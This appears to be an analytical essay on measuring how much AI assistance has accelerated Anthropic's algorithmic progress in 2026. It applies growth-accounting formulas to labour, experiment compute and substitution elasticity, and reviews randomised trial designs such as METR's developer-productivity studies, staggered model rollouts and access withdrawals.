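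If a one-time improvement in reinforcement learning caused the whole change, the trend line should have steepened in late 2025 and stayed straight since. AI assistance grew much stronger during 2026, so its effect should steepen the line through the year. dprkay guesses that Anthropic moved at about 1.5 times its old pace for much of 2026 and reached 2x only recently. The scores in Anthropic's system cards fit this guess somewhat better than a straight line, because they rose at only about the old pace from Mythos Preview in April to Mythos 5.1 in September. The faster recent growth appears once METR adds the internal models. But the error in each score is large enough that the line could still be straight, and an unusually large training run could also cause a late rise.

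Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, attributes the recent speed-up partly to progress becoming easier, as it did with reinforcement learning, and partly to AI adding to the research effort. If progress has sped up but AI is not responsible, the same research effort must now produce more than it used to. That would be good news for a developer, since its researchers' work would be worth more, as would any work that AI adds later.

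If Anthropic merely took the step that OpenAI took in 2024, its pace should level off in 2027 at around twice the old one, but if AI assistance is responsible and keeps improving, the pace should keep rising. On the public evidence, nostalgebraist's account better explains why the trend steepened in late 2025. For the pace in October 2026, the evidence is too limited to decide between the two explanations. The main reason to favour METR's is that METR saw the reinforcement learning metrics and the compute figures and still attributed most of the speedup to AI.

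Anthropic could let others check this without describing its methods by publishing the compute it used for reinforcement learning in each quarter since early 2024, as a multiple of the first quarter's figure. A steep rise in the runs that led to the late-2025 models would support nostalgebraist's explanation of how the bend began. If the growth then slowed to the growth rate of total compute while the index kept climbing at 29 points a year, reinforcement learning compute would not explain the index's continued speed well.

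## Separating AI's contribution from more compute and more staff

METR's judgement that AI accounts for about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration rests mostly on evidence that readers can't see. Readers can still use growth accounting, a standard method in economics, to work out what such a division requires. It divides the growth of an output, such as a country's production, among its inputs. Here the output is algorithmic progress, and the main inputs are research labour and experiment compute.

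### Dividing up a growth rate

Greenblatt's rough formula, with a term added for everything else, is

P = A × L^0.55 × K^0.45

- P is the pace of algorithmic progress, meaning the yearly growth in the logarithm of the compute multipliers.
- L is research labour, which rises when the company hires researchers or when AI makes each of them faster.
- K is experiment compute.
- A covers everything else, such as how easy discoveries are to find at the time.

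Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

ln P = ln A + 0.55 × ln L + 0.45 × ln K

Each input's share of a speed-up is its term's share of the change in ln P. Suppose a developer's multipliers grow 2.5 times as fast as before. AI has made its researchers 2.5 times as productive, and the developer has 1.2 times as many researchers and twice as much experiment compute as it would have had if its old trends had continued. AI then contributes 0.50 to the change in ln P, extra staff 0.10 and extra compute 0.31, which add up to ln 2.5 apart from rounding. AI therefore accounts for 55% of the speed-up, extra staff for 11% and extra compute for 34%.

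Staff and compute can explain faster progress only to the extent that they rose above their earlier trends. The company was already hiring people and buying chips when progress was slower, so continued growth on the same trend can't explain why progress sped up.

If the measured inputs explain less than the whole speed-up, the remainder is counted in A, along with any error in the measurements or the exponents. A would therefore include gains from large-scale reinforcement learning and from catching up with competitors. Todd noted that Anthropic had been behind on the public index before Mythos Preview and might simply have caught up.

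The exponents are judgements. Greenblatt took the formula from a simplified version of a forecasting model by the AI Futures Project, a research group, and changed some of its constants. We can check the exponents against what companies spend. Under this formula, 1% more labour raises the pace by 0.55% and adds 1% to the research payroll, while 1% more compute raises the pace by 0.45% and adds 1% to the bill for experiments. A company that divides its budget well will therefore spend 55% of it on people and 45% on compute.

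Anthropic's spending seems to lean further towards compute. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it for research and development. To match the exponents, Anthropic would have needed to spend more than $5.4 billion on research staff in the same six months, enough to pay 5,000 people over $1 million each. Part of the R&D compute went to final training runs, which don't belong in K. But even if only half of the R&D compute went to experiments, the matching payroll would be $2.7 billion.

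This suggests a labour exponent below 0.55, but only for labour that a company adds by hiring. Cotra thinks Anthropic probably could not have hired enough people to speed up its research as much as AI has. Making existing researchers faster avoids the difficulty of coordinating more people, so the exponent on speed could be well above the exponent on headcount. Payroll data can only be used to estimate the exponent on headcount.

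Under the formula, hiring is unlikely to explain Anthropic's acceleration. To make multipliers grow 2.5 times as fast through hiring alone, the company would need 5.3 times as many researchers as on its old trend, even with no loss to coordination. Having 1.5 times as many would raise the pace by at most 25%. To get the same 2.5-fold acceleration from experiment compute alone, the company would need 7.7 times as much compute as on its old trend.

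### From a doubling to the labour behind it

Researchers can also use growth accounting in reverse to infer the labour uplift that would produce a measured speed-up. Cotra's estimate of about 10x comes from this kind of calculation.

Let c be the earlier growth rate of training compute and a the earlier growth rate of compute multipliers, both in logarithms. Effective compute then grew at a rate of a + c. If that rate doubles while training compute grows as before, the new growth rate of multipliers, a′, has to satisfy

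a′ + c = 2 × (a + c)

so a′ = 2a + c, and

a′ / a = 2 + c/a

Growth in training compute hasn't sped up, so for overall progress to double, better methods must contribute more than twice as much as before. They must contribute 3 times as much if methods and compute used to contribute equally, and 2.5 times as much if methods used to contribute twice as much as compute.

Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* put the growth of training compute at about 4 to 5x a year, using data up to May 2024. With fourfold growth, the result depends on which estimate of algorithmic progress one uses:

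| Earlier growth of multipliers, per year | Basis | Required speed-up of multipliers | Labour uplift, with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6x | Small-scale retraining, pretraining only | 4.9 | 24x |
| 2.8x | Ho and colleagues' regression on loss | 3.3 | 11x |
| 6x | Ho and colleagues' capability index | 2.8 | 7.7x |
| 10x | Epoch AI's best guess for all training | 2.6 | 6.8x |
| 16x | MIRI's median | 2.5 | 6.3x |

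The last column squares the required speed-up, as Cotra does. This assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally and that experiment compute stays on trend. Cotra's range of 2.5 to 3 for the multipliers matches the lower rows. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 instead, the last column would show 5.3x for a multiplier of 2.5 and 7.4x for a multiplier of 3.

The top rows cover only pretraining, while Anthropic's index counts gains from every stage of training, so the lower rows are probably a closer match. But these rates are poorly known. Epoch AI warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates of software progress by nearly a factor of ten.

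### Discoveries that get harder to find

The required uplift also grows over time, because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. Economists describe this as ideas getting harder to find, and in the formula, A falls as the multipliers accumulate. Before AI helped much, developers maintained a steady pace because their staff and compute kept growing.

That history indicates how quickly A falls. Suppose a developer's research staff grew 1.5-fold a year and its experiment compute fourfold, so the product of the two grew sixfold, and this was just enough to keep the pace constant. One ordinary year of progress then makes the next discoveries hard enough to require six times as much labour and compute, multiplied together. If the multipliers now grow x times as fast, a calendar year brings x ordinary years of progress, and the product has to rise by a factor of 6^x. Ordinary hiring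 and chip purchases supply a factor of 6, so AI has to supply the rest. With equal exponents, the labour uplift needed after t years is

uplift = x² × 6^((x − 1) × t)

| Speed-up of multipliers | At the start | After 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4x | 6.3x | 9.8x | 24x |
| 2.5 | 6.3x | 12x | 24x | 92x |
| 3 | 9x | 22x | 54x | 324x |

Cotra's 10x fits a twofold speed-up that has lasted six months, or a 2.5-fold one that has lasted about two months. If these growth figures are roughly right, AI alone can't have kept Anthropic's multipliers growing 2.5 times as fast for the whole year to October 2026, because that would require an uplift of 92x, which few people would believe. This supports METR's view that other causes mattered in late 2025 and that AI's share grew later. It would also be consistent with Anthropic's experiment compute having risen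 above its trend, because AI would then account for less of the speed-up.

If AI's boost to researchers' productivity stops growing, the resulting speed-up in algorithmic progress fades. For example, if AI made researchers 6.3 times as productive and then stopped improving, multipliers would at first grow 2.5 times as fast, but their growth would slow towards the old rate as discoveries got harder. The developer would still be ahead of where the old trend would have put it. A later slowdown therefore wouldn't show that AI had never helped.

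### The extra chips

Cotra assumes in the derivation that experiment compute stays on its old trend, but Tadepalli disputes this. Faster researchers have more ideas ready to test, so each additional chip is worth more to them.

Greenblatt's formula gives the size of the response. The benefit of one more unit of compute is proportional to (L/K)^0.55. If AI multiplies L by k, this benefit rises, and the company should buy compute until the benefit is again no higher than the price. With a constant price, that happens when K has also risen by a factor of k. The pace of progress then rises by

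k^0.55 × k^0.45 = k

On a log scale, 55% of this rise is attributed to AI and 45% to compute. Tadepalli applies this split to METR's 80%. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, this attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI, 36% to experiment compute and the original 20% to everything else.

METR's finding about training compute doesn't cover experiments. METR also did not foresee a significant shortage of experiment compute in the next twelve months. Tadepalli takes this to mean that Anthropic can simply add more of it. Some of METR's interviews are consistent with this. One researcher described being limited only by ideas and compute, no longer by code.

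The objection also changes how much labour uplift is required. If labour and experiment compute both rise by the same factor, a 2.5-fold speed-up of multipliers requires an uplift of only 2.5x, compared with 5.3x if compute stays on trend. After allowing for harder discoveries, Cotra's 10x becomes the square root of 10, or about 3.2x. A developer with ten times the labour and no extra compute would produce equally good models at the same dates as one with 3.2 times as much of both, so a capability index would be the same in either case.

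### How far the 44% depends on its assumptions

The price of compute is unlikely to stay constant for a company that wants much more of it. Extra chips come either from new purchases or from work that the company would otherwise have done with them, and the cheapest sources go first. If the marginal price rises by a factor of 2^ε each time experiment compute doubles, the company stops buying sooner. AI's share of what AI and compute contribute together is then

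(0.55 + ε) / (1 + ε)

| Marginal price after each doubling of experiment compute | AI's share of the joint contribution | AI's share of the whole acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 55% | 44% |
| Up 15% | 62.5% | 50% |
| Up 41% | 70% | 56% |
| Twice as high | 77.5% | 62% |
| 2.4 times as high | 80% | 64% |

The last row nearly matches a test in Tadepalli's post. Barlark reports that AI reaches 80% only if the marginal cost rises about 2.5-fold with every doubling, which fits the calculation if the 80% refers to the joint contribution. Such a steep rise seems unlikely, but a price rise of 15% per doubling is enough to overturn Tadepalli's other conclusion, that AI's share of the acceleration is below one half.

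Evidence from the chip market is mixed on how steep the rise is. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) estimates that demand for tokens is growing much faster than the supply of compute to produce them, which should push prices up for everyone. But *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* (Epoch AI, 2026) finds that most of the world's AI compute probably goes to other users, so a single developer can expand quickly by outbidding them, at least for a while.

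Tadepalli also assumes that Anthropic adjusted its compute quickly. AI would get 80% of the joint contribution only if the company had made less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year. Tadepalli would be "shocked" if the leading developers did not review their allocation of compute every month. But a shorter delay would be enough to change the headline result, because AI's share of the whole acceleration passes one half if Anthropic made less than about 73% of the adjustment.

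Moving existing chips between uses could supply only part of it. Serving customers took less than a third of Anthropic's compute bill in the first half of 2026, and R&D took more than half. If the company had moved all of its serving compute to R&D, its R&D compute would have risen by less than two thirds. It could also move chips from final training runs to experiments. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, of which about $5 billion went to R&D, and that the final training runs of released models took only a minority of the $5 billion. If Anthropic divides its R&D compute similarly, giving all of it to experiments would less than double the compute that experiments get now.

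A larger increase needs new chips, and Anthropic has been buying them quickly. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that OpenAI's spending is growing more slowly, at 3x a year. Anthropic's spending may also have grown faster than its own 4x trend. The $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026 averages about $4.5 billion a quarter, and the third-quarter figure was nearly $10 billion. If the two figures cover the same costs, spending more than doubled in about four and a half months, which is equivalent to growing eight- or ninefold a year.

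Tadepalli's account requires growth of about this size. If AI and extra compute together made multipliers grow 2 to 2.5 times as fast, experiment compute should have ended the year at 2 to 2.5 times its trend, which is eight- to tenfold growth if the trend is fourfold. This gives Tadepalli's account some support, but the match is loose. The figures cover spending on all uses, and experiments run in the third quarter came too late to improve most of the models METR measured. Anthropic may also have signed the contracts before its researchers sped up, in which case the chips were not a response to AI assistance.

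AI's share of the acceleration also rises with the labour exponent, passing one half once the exponent exceeds 0.625, which is inside the range Greenblatt considers plausible. Tadepalli replies that the AI companies spend less on staff than on R&D compute, so labour's exponent should be below 0.55. As already described, however, payroll shows the value of adding staff and is little evidence of the value of making them faster.

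Tadepalli's general point is therefore better supported than the specific number. If experiment compute rose well above its trend, AI's direct contribution is smaller than 80%, but modest changes to the assumptions put it anywhere from about 40% to 65%.

### Should AI get credit for the chips?

If Anthropic bought chips because AI had made its researchers faster, the chips' contribution could reasonably count as an effect of AI. Tadepalli suggests that METR may have counted it that way, since much of the extra compute would have been of little use without AI, but readers can't check whether METR did.

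Counting the chips one way or the other answers a different question about what would have happened otherwise. Suppose AI makes a company's researchers 2.5 times as productive, and the company responds by raising its experiment compute to 2.5 times its trend. Greenblatt's formula gives the pace of algorithmic progress in each case:

| AI assistance | Extra chips | Pace relative to the old one |
|---|---|---|
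| Yes | Yes | 2.5x |
| No | Yes | 1.51x |
| Yes | No | 1.66x |
| No | No | 1x |

AI's share of the increase over the old pace is either 66% or 100%, depending on the comparison, and both answers are correct. If the company lost its AI tools tomorrow and kept the chips, the pace would fall from 2.5x to 1.51x, a loss of 66% of the increase. If AI had never become useful, the company would not have bought the extra chips either, and the pace would have stayed at 1x, so AI accounts for the whole increase.

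Removing the chips but keeping the AI lowers the pace to 1.66x, so the chips account for 56% of the increase. AI's 66% and the chips' 56% add up to more than 100% because AI and chips make each other more valuable, and that joint benefit is counted toward whichever input is removed. Splitting the increase by logarithms avoids this double counting and attributes 55% to AI and 45% to chips, but these shares don't show how much the pace would fall without either input.

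Someone who wants to know whether AI set off the acceleration should include the chips the company bought because of AI. A government considering a limit on experiment compute needs to estimate the speed-up with AI but no extra chips. In that case, the limit would remove more than half of the speed-up. Tadepalli similarly argues that the analysis favours rules that restrict R&D compute. The distinction also matters for Anthropic's safety policy. In Cotra's paraphrase, the policy's test is whether a doubling is plausibly due to AI automating research "rather than acceleration in compute or other inputs".

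Additional chips count toward AI's contribution only if the company would not have bought them without AI assistance in its research, so counting them requires knowing why the company bought them. Anthropic can afford more compute because customers pay for Claude and investors expect them to pay more. A purchase funded by rising sales is in some sense a consequence of AI, but it would have happened even if Claude had been useless to Anthropic's own researchers. The same is true of purchases meant to keep up with a competitor.

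### When labour can't replace compute

In Greenblatt's formula, a company can make up for scarce compute with enough labour. Researchers can do this to some extent, for example by designing smaller experiments or choosing more carefully which ideas to test. But it may be impossible to learn how a method behaves at large scale without running it at that scale, however many researchers or agents a company has.

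Economists describe how easily one input replaces another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. A more general formula includes it:

P = A × (0.55 × L^ρ + 0.45 × K^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Both inputs start at 1 here. As σ approaches 1, this becomes Greenblatt's formula. When σ is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, so a lot of one can make up for a shortage of the other. They are complements when σ is below 1, so the scarcer input limits progress, and at σ = 0 extra labour adds nothing without extra compute.

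The next table keeps experiment compute on its trend and shows how much labour alone can do:

| Elasticity σ | Pace with 4x labour | Pace with 10x labour | Pace with unlimited labour | Labour uplift needed for 2.5x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1x | 1x | 1x | Impossible |
| 0.5 | 1.7x | 2.0x | 2.2x | Impossible |
| 0.8 | 2.0x | 3.0x | 24x | 6.4x |
| 1 | 2.1x | 3.5x | No limit | 5.3x |
| 2.6 | 2.5x | 5.1x | No limit | 4.1x |

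With a fourfold uplift, the rows for σ from 0.5 to 2.6 differ by less than a factor of 1.5, so data from a period of modest uplift would hardly distinguish them. The differences grow as AI gets more capable. At σ = 0.5, even AI that did unlimited research work would make algorithms improve only 2.2 times as fast until the company bought more chips.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated σ in 2025 using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They looked at how the companies' mix of research compute and staff changed as compute became cheaper relative to salaries. If the two are substitutes, companies should shift strongly towards whichever gets cheaper. Their baseline model gave a σ of about 2.6, which makes staff and compute good substitutes. Their other model takes into account that experiments have to grow along with the largest AI models, so a fixed amount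 of compute allows fewer useful experiments each year. It gave a σ of about zero.

The two models used data from the same companies and years but produced nearly opposite results because they differ on what counts as a useful experiment. The baseline is more accurate if researchers can learn what they need from small models, while the other is more accurate if the value of important methods, like the scale-dependent ones that Gundlach and colleagues identified, can be seen only in large runs. The estimates also rely on only four companies and about a decade of data, so they could reflect other trends. Salaries and chip budgets both rose steeply in those years for reasons such as competition for staff and easier fundraising.

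Further argument has not narrowed the range much. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* says experts disagree wildly about whether limited compute would prevent an explosive feedback loop of AI improving AI, and it calls for experimental evidence. Assigning different amounts of compute to similar research teams would provide some, because the amount each team received would not depend on how promising its ideas were.

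Anthropic's acceleration is evidence about σ only when combined with figures for experiment compute. If the company's multipliers really grew 2.5 times as fast while experiment compute stayed on trend, σ must be above 0.5, unless labour matters more than the formula allows or something outside the formula contributed. If experiment compute rose 2.5-fold above its trend along with labour, any σ is possible, because scaling both inputs together raises the pace equally in every row.

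Credit is also harder to divide when AI and compute are complements. In the extreme case of σ = 0, neither AI nor more compute achieves anything without the other, so AI gets no credit if it is added first and all the credit if it is added last. Averaging over the two orders, as Ho and colleagues did with Shapley values, gives each half the credit. That is a fair convention, but it doesn't predict the effect of removing either one, which would eliminate the whole gain. According to Barlark, Tadepalli finds that for less extreme complements, AI's share would stay below 75% even if the marginal price of compute rose fourfold with every doubling.

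### The data a developer would have to disclose

Outsiders can estimate some inputs. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* tracks how much compute the leading developers have, but the accounting also depends on how each company divides that compute. Anthropic calls compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*), so it is reasonable to ask companies how they divide it.

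EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that AI-driven research took about 12% of Anthropic's R&D compute between 13 and 20 July, and safety work about 6%. Anthropic has published these figures for only one week, so they can't show the trend that the accounting needs.

Labour and compute are also not cleanly separate, because an AI agent does research labour but runs on chips that could have run experiments. If the whole 12% went to running agents and would otherwise have gone to experiments, the experiments lost 12% of their compute and the pace of progress fell by about 6% under Greenblatt's formula. AI's net contribution is its labour uplift minus that loss. If the 12% also includes experiments that agents launched, that part belongs in K. The agents' own compute does not, because counting it as experiment compute would attribute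 AI's work to compute.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) describe a system that could produce the missing figures, although they designed it to verify a slowdown. The developer logs every job on its chips, recording the hours used, chip type, owner, code and data, and links each R&D job to any agent that started it. It then converts the hours to a common unit, sorts the jobs by purpose, estimates how much capacity was idle and publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor checks the totals. Dean and Larsen think stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6% even if the developer had reason to cheat.

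A 6% error would be small enough for growth accounting, since it changes the contribution of experiment compute by less than 3 percentage points of the pace. But the proposed categories are too broad. "Capabilities R&D" includes experiments, final training runs, data generation and the internal use of AI for all of these. The logs would allow a finer division, because they record each job's purpose and which agent started it.

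For Anthropic, the full calculation would need the following:

| Quantity, by quarter since early 2024 | Use in the calculation | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of each model | Gives c, and tests whether it sped up | METR's statement that faster growth does not explain the acceleration |
| Compute multipliers from retraining old and new recipes | Gives a, and the speed-up to be explained | Nothing recent |
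| Experiment compute, without final training runs | Gives K | Total R&D takes more than half of the compute bill |
| Compute used to run research agents | Keeps AI labour separate from K | A share for one week in July, broadly defined |
| Research staff, and the hours they work on capabilities | Gives the human part of L | METR saw headcount data |
| Labour uplift from AI | Gives the AI part of L | Surveys and code counts |
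| Dates of and reasons for large chip purchases | Shows which chips AI assistance caused | Total spending |

Anthropic could publish most of these as multiples of their early 2024 values, which would show trends without revealing budgets. The most useful single figure for settling the dispute with Tadepalli would be the yearly growth of experiment compute.

Even with all of these figures, the exponents and σ would remain uncertain, because labour and compute grow together within one company and its history can't show the separate effect of each. The labour uplift is also hard to estimate, because staff adopt AI tools for the tasks where they expect the tools to help most. Estimating it properly requires comparing similar work done with and without AI.

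## Controlled comparisons inside one developer

A developer that wants to know how much AI speeds up its researchers can give some of them more access to AI than others and compare what they achieve. Comparing this year with last year gives weaker evidence, because the company has also hired people and bought chips. In a controlled comparison, both groups work over the same months with the same compute and similar staff, and only their access to AI differs.

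The developer should assign access to agents at random, because the researchers who adopt a new tool first are often already the most productive. If a team was 1.5 times as fast as the others before it started using agents, comparing it with them afterwards would show a gain of 1.5x even if the agents made no difference. Random assignment spreads such differences over both groups, and any remaining chance imbalance shrinks as the groups grow.

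### Tasks with and without AI

The model case is a trial that METR ran in the first half of 2025, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. Each programmer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task, with equal probability. When AI was allowed, most programmers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

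The study measured how long the programmers took to finish each task, including any changes a reviewer asked for. Because they defined each task before the coin flip, AI could not improve the result by leading them to write more code or split the same work into smaller pieces.

The programmers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The raw difference was 34%, but the 19% figure corrects for the AI tasks being slightly harder, judging by the programmers' forecasts. The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed the cut had been 20%. Economics experts had predicted a cut of 39%, and machine learning experts 38%.

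Screen recordings and interviews suggested some reasons for the slowdown. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and they knew their projects, which averaged more than a million lines of code, far better than the models did. In an earlier trial, AI cut coding time by 56%, but the task was to write a very basic web server from scratch. We can infer little about the tools of late 2026 from the 19% slowdown, but it is still relevant that experienced people who had just spent many hours with a tool were wrong about whether it had made them faster or slower.

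This design estimates how much permission to use AI changes the time needed for a task that someone has already chosen. That differs from the effect of using AI, because the programmers didn't use it in about 16% of the recorded tasks where they could have. The design also leaves out any benefit from choosing better tasks. It works only if people are willing to do half of their tasks without AI, and by late 2025 many were not.

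### When people refuse to work without AI

METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues) reported the results in February 2026. Tasks took the returning programmers 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. They took the new programmers 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Neither result rules out that AI had no effect, and METR thinks both probably understate the time saved.

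The reason is that some programmers and tasks were missing from the data. Some programmers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it.

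Suppose AI halves the time a programmer needs for half of their tasks and makes no difference to the rest. If all the tasks take equally long by hand, a random sample of them would show a 25% time saving. If the programmer keeps every task that AI would speed up out of the trial, the trial would show no saving. METR's trial had a milder version of this problem, since only a minority of people and tasks seem to have been missing. But the missing people were the heaviest users of AI, who may matter most at an AI company.

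Measuring time had also become harder, because some programmers worked on something else while an agent ran and struggled to say how long each task had taken. If someone supervises three agents on three tasks for two hours and records two hours for each, the recorded total is six hours instead of two. Some participants also left tasks unfinished when they had to work without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If people abandon the hardest of these tasks, the remaining ones make working without AI look faster than it is.

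*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tries to estimate how much the missing data could matter. Its estimate of the overall speed-up rises from about 6% to about 20% under assumptions chosen to favour large gains. Even 20% is far below the twofold gain that heavy users at Anthropic reported in late 2025, although a reanalysis can't recover tasks that nobody submitted. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR says the new data suggest a material speed-up but calls this trial method "now unreliable".

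An AI company could avoid some of these problems because it can assign work to its staff instead of asking for volunteers. But it would lose a lot of research during the trial. If AI doubles researchers' output, taking it away from 100 of them for a month would lose the company 50 months of one researcher's work at the current pace. The loss grows as AI becomes more useful.

### Assigning older and newer models

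METR's possible redesigns included giving every participant the same fixed task, and assigning people rather than tasks to each condition. A fixed task stops participants from holding back the tasks where AI helps most. Assigning people makes each person a single data point, so the trial needs more participants. It also makes refusals a bigger problem if one group has to give up AI altogether, though giving that group an older model largely solves this.

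METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) describes a pilot of this design. Participants had eight hours of active work to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model, which means training an existing model further for a particular purpose. METR randomly gave them either Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast.

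This is the closest public trial to the work in question, because making training code faster is part of AI research. But the task has a clear score, and the participants didn't have to decide what was worth working on. The 1.8x also measures hours saved, which can be large even when the final results are close. If most of the improvement comes in the first few hours, a group with a slightly better model can reach the other group's final score in half the time and then gain little more.

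The comparison measures one model's advantage over another, so it can't show how much faster people work with AI than without it. A developer could estimate that by comparing each new model with the last and multiplying the results. Three steps of 1.5x, 1.4x and 1.8x would give a total of about 3.8x. If each step has an independent error of 20%, the total has an error of about 35%. The steps also have to use comparable tasks, or gains from more suitable work could be mistaken for gains from better models.

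People know which model they have, so those with the older one may try less hard, which would exaggerate the newer model's advantage. They may also use the newer model through a colleague's account, which would understate its advantage.

### Staggering a new model's release

A developer about to give its staff a new internal model can run a trial by randomly choosing which teams get it first. Every team eventually gets the model, so the trial requires little sacrifice. For a few weeks, the teams still waiting show what the others would probably have achieved without it.

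Suppose the early teams completed 4 experiments per researcher in the month before they got the model and 7 in the month after, while the waiting teams went from 5 to 6 over the same two months. The early teams' rate rose 1.75-fold, but the waiting teams' rate rose 1.2-fold without the model, perhaps because new chips had arrived. Dividing 1.75 by 1.2 gives the model's effect, about 1.46x.

The main weakness is the short wait. If staff need four weeks to learn to use a model well, a six-week delay means the early teams use it well for only two weeks before the others get it. That may be enough to see a change in completed experiments but not in compute multipliers, which take months to measure. Waiting teams may also postpone work they expect the new model to do for them, which makes them look slow and the model look better than it is. If managers give the model first to the teams that ask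 most insistently, the assignment is no longer random.

### Taking access away

The reverse experiment removes a tool that people already use. The US government did this by accident in June 2026, when an export-control order cut off access to Claude Fable 5 for about two and a half weeks. Programmers who had used it in Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, went back to an older model, mostly Opus 4.8. Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), an AI-written article, summarises a study by Yining Hua of Harvard, which found that the rate at which these programmers merged code barely changed. Five model upgrades in 2026 also brought no reliable rise in merged work, whereas starting to use a coding agent brought a much larger increase.

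The shutdown's date had nothing to do with the programmers' plans, so although it was not random, it is better evidence than most comparisons of people who chose different tools. The result seems to conflict with the 1.8x in METR's pilot. One reason may be that the programmers fell back on Opus 4.8, a newer model than the pilot's Opus 4.6. Another may be that review can limit how much code people merge, however quickly they write it. The two results are compatible if a better model greatly speeds up a well-defined task but most of that gain is lost in the rest of the process.

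A planned withdrawal estimates how much a company would lose if its AI disappeared tomorrow. This can be more than it gained from AI, because people who have relied on agents for a year may have become slower at working by hand and may be left with code they never learned to understand. Anthropic has studied the concern about skills in a randomised trial in which software developers learned to use an unfamiliar Python library with or without AI.

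A short withdrawal can also understate or overstate the loss. Researchers may keep using tools, data and half-finished projects that AI produced beforehand, which would make the loss look too small. They may also postpone work until access returns, which would make it look too large, so the developer should count output both during the withdrawal and in the weeks after it. Randomising which teams lose access, and in which weeks, would prevent a company-wide deadline or holiday from distorting the result.

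### Parallel teams on one research problem

None of these designs directly measures whether AI helps researchers choose what to work on. To test that, a developer has to give several teams the same open problem, the same compute and enough time to pursue their own ideas. Chan and colleagues propose comparing teams of people, AI systems working alone, and mixed teams whose rules for how people and AI work together are set in advance.

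The result could be a compute multiplier, which makes this the most direct test of whether AI speeds up algorithmic progress. Suppose that after two months, the human teams' improvements give an average multiplier of 1.10, the AI systems' 1.05 and the mixed teams' 1.25. On a log scale, the mixed teams would have made about 2.3 times as much progress as the human teams, and more than the human teams and the AI systems combined. This would suggest that AI is valuable as an assistant but a poor replacement for human researchers. If the AI systems working alone did best, the people in the mixed teams would be holding them back, and the developer could probably automate more of the work.

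How much people add to mixed teams depends on what they do there. Chan and colleagues point out that if the people mostly check the AI's work, a better result for mixed teams means that human oversight improves the research, but if people and AI split the work and hardly interact, the same result doesn't show whether oversight helps. The participants' skill also matters, since a model that helps new graduates a great deal may add little to a team of senior researchers.

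Teams can also differ in ways that have nothing to do with AI. *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026) describes three teams of four applied AI researchers who had 100 minutes to produce an empirical paper on a shared topic. Once the teams had settled on a problem statement, an autonomous system received it too and worked without human help for the remaining time. Every team could use AI and chose its own style of prompting, so there was no human-only team and no random assignment. According to the paper, the autonomous system is not a controlled comparison. Even without these faults, three teams would be too few to separate the effect of AI from differences in the teams' ability.

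The developer also has to decide whether the agents' compute comes out of their team's allocation. If it does, and each team gets 1,000 chip-hours, a mixed team whose agents use 200 has 800 left for its experiments. If the agents get extra chips instead, the mixed team has more compute as well as more AI, and the trial can no longer separate their effects.

Judging the results by automatic tests alone would favour the AI systems. An entry in METR's *Notes* found that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the code changes by recent AI agents that pass a standard benchmark's tests. For a research problem, people who don't know which team produced which recipe should retrain each one from scratch and remeasure the multiplier.

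### Trials at frontier developers

Engineering Enablement's *How much does AI impact development speed?* describes a 2024 randomised trial that Google ran on its own staff. In the trial, 96 full-time engineers did one complex programming task in Google's internal systems, with or without three AI features. Engineers with the features were about 21% faster. The trial took place before coding agents were very useful, and the task was ordinary software engineering.

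No randomised trial of AI assistance on machine-learning research at a frontier developer appears to be public. This is striking because the companies have published many surveys and code counts, and they regularly give new models to hundreds of researchers. A company that had run such a trial might keep it private for the reasons Anthropic gave for its redactions.

### How many teams a trial needs

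Research teams progress at very different rates even with the same tools, so a trial needs enough of them for these differences to average out. The number of teams needed in each group is roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / (ln R)²

- R is the true effect of AI on a team's rate of progress, such as 1.5.
- s is the spread (standard deviation) of the logarithm of the rate among teams with the same access to AI.
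- 1.96 comes from accepting a 5% risk of finding an effect when there is none.
- 0.84 comes from wanting an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size R, which statisticians call 80% power.

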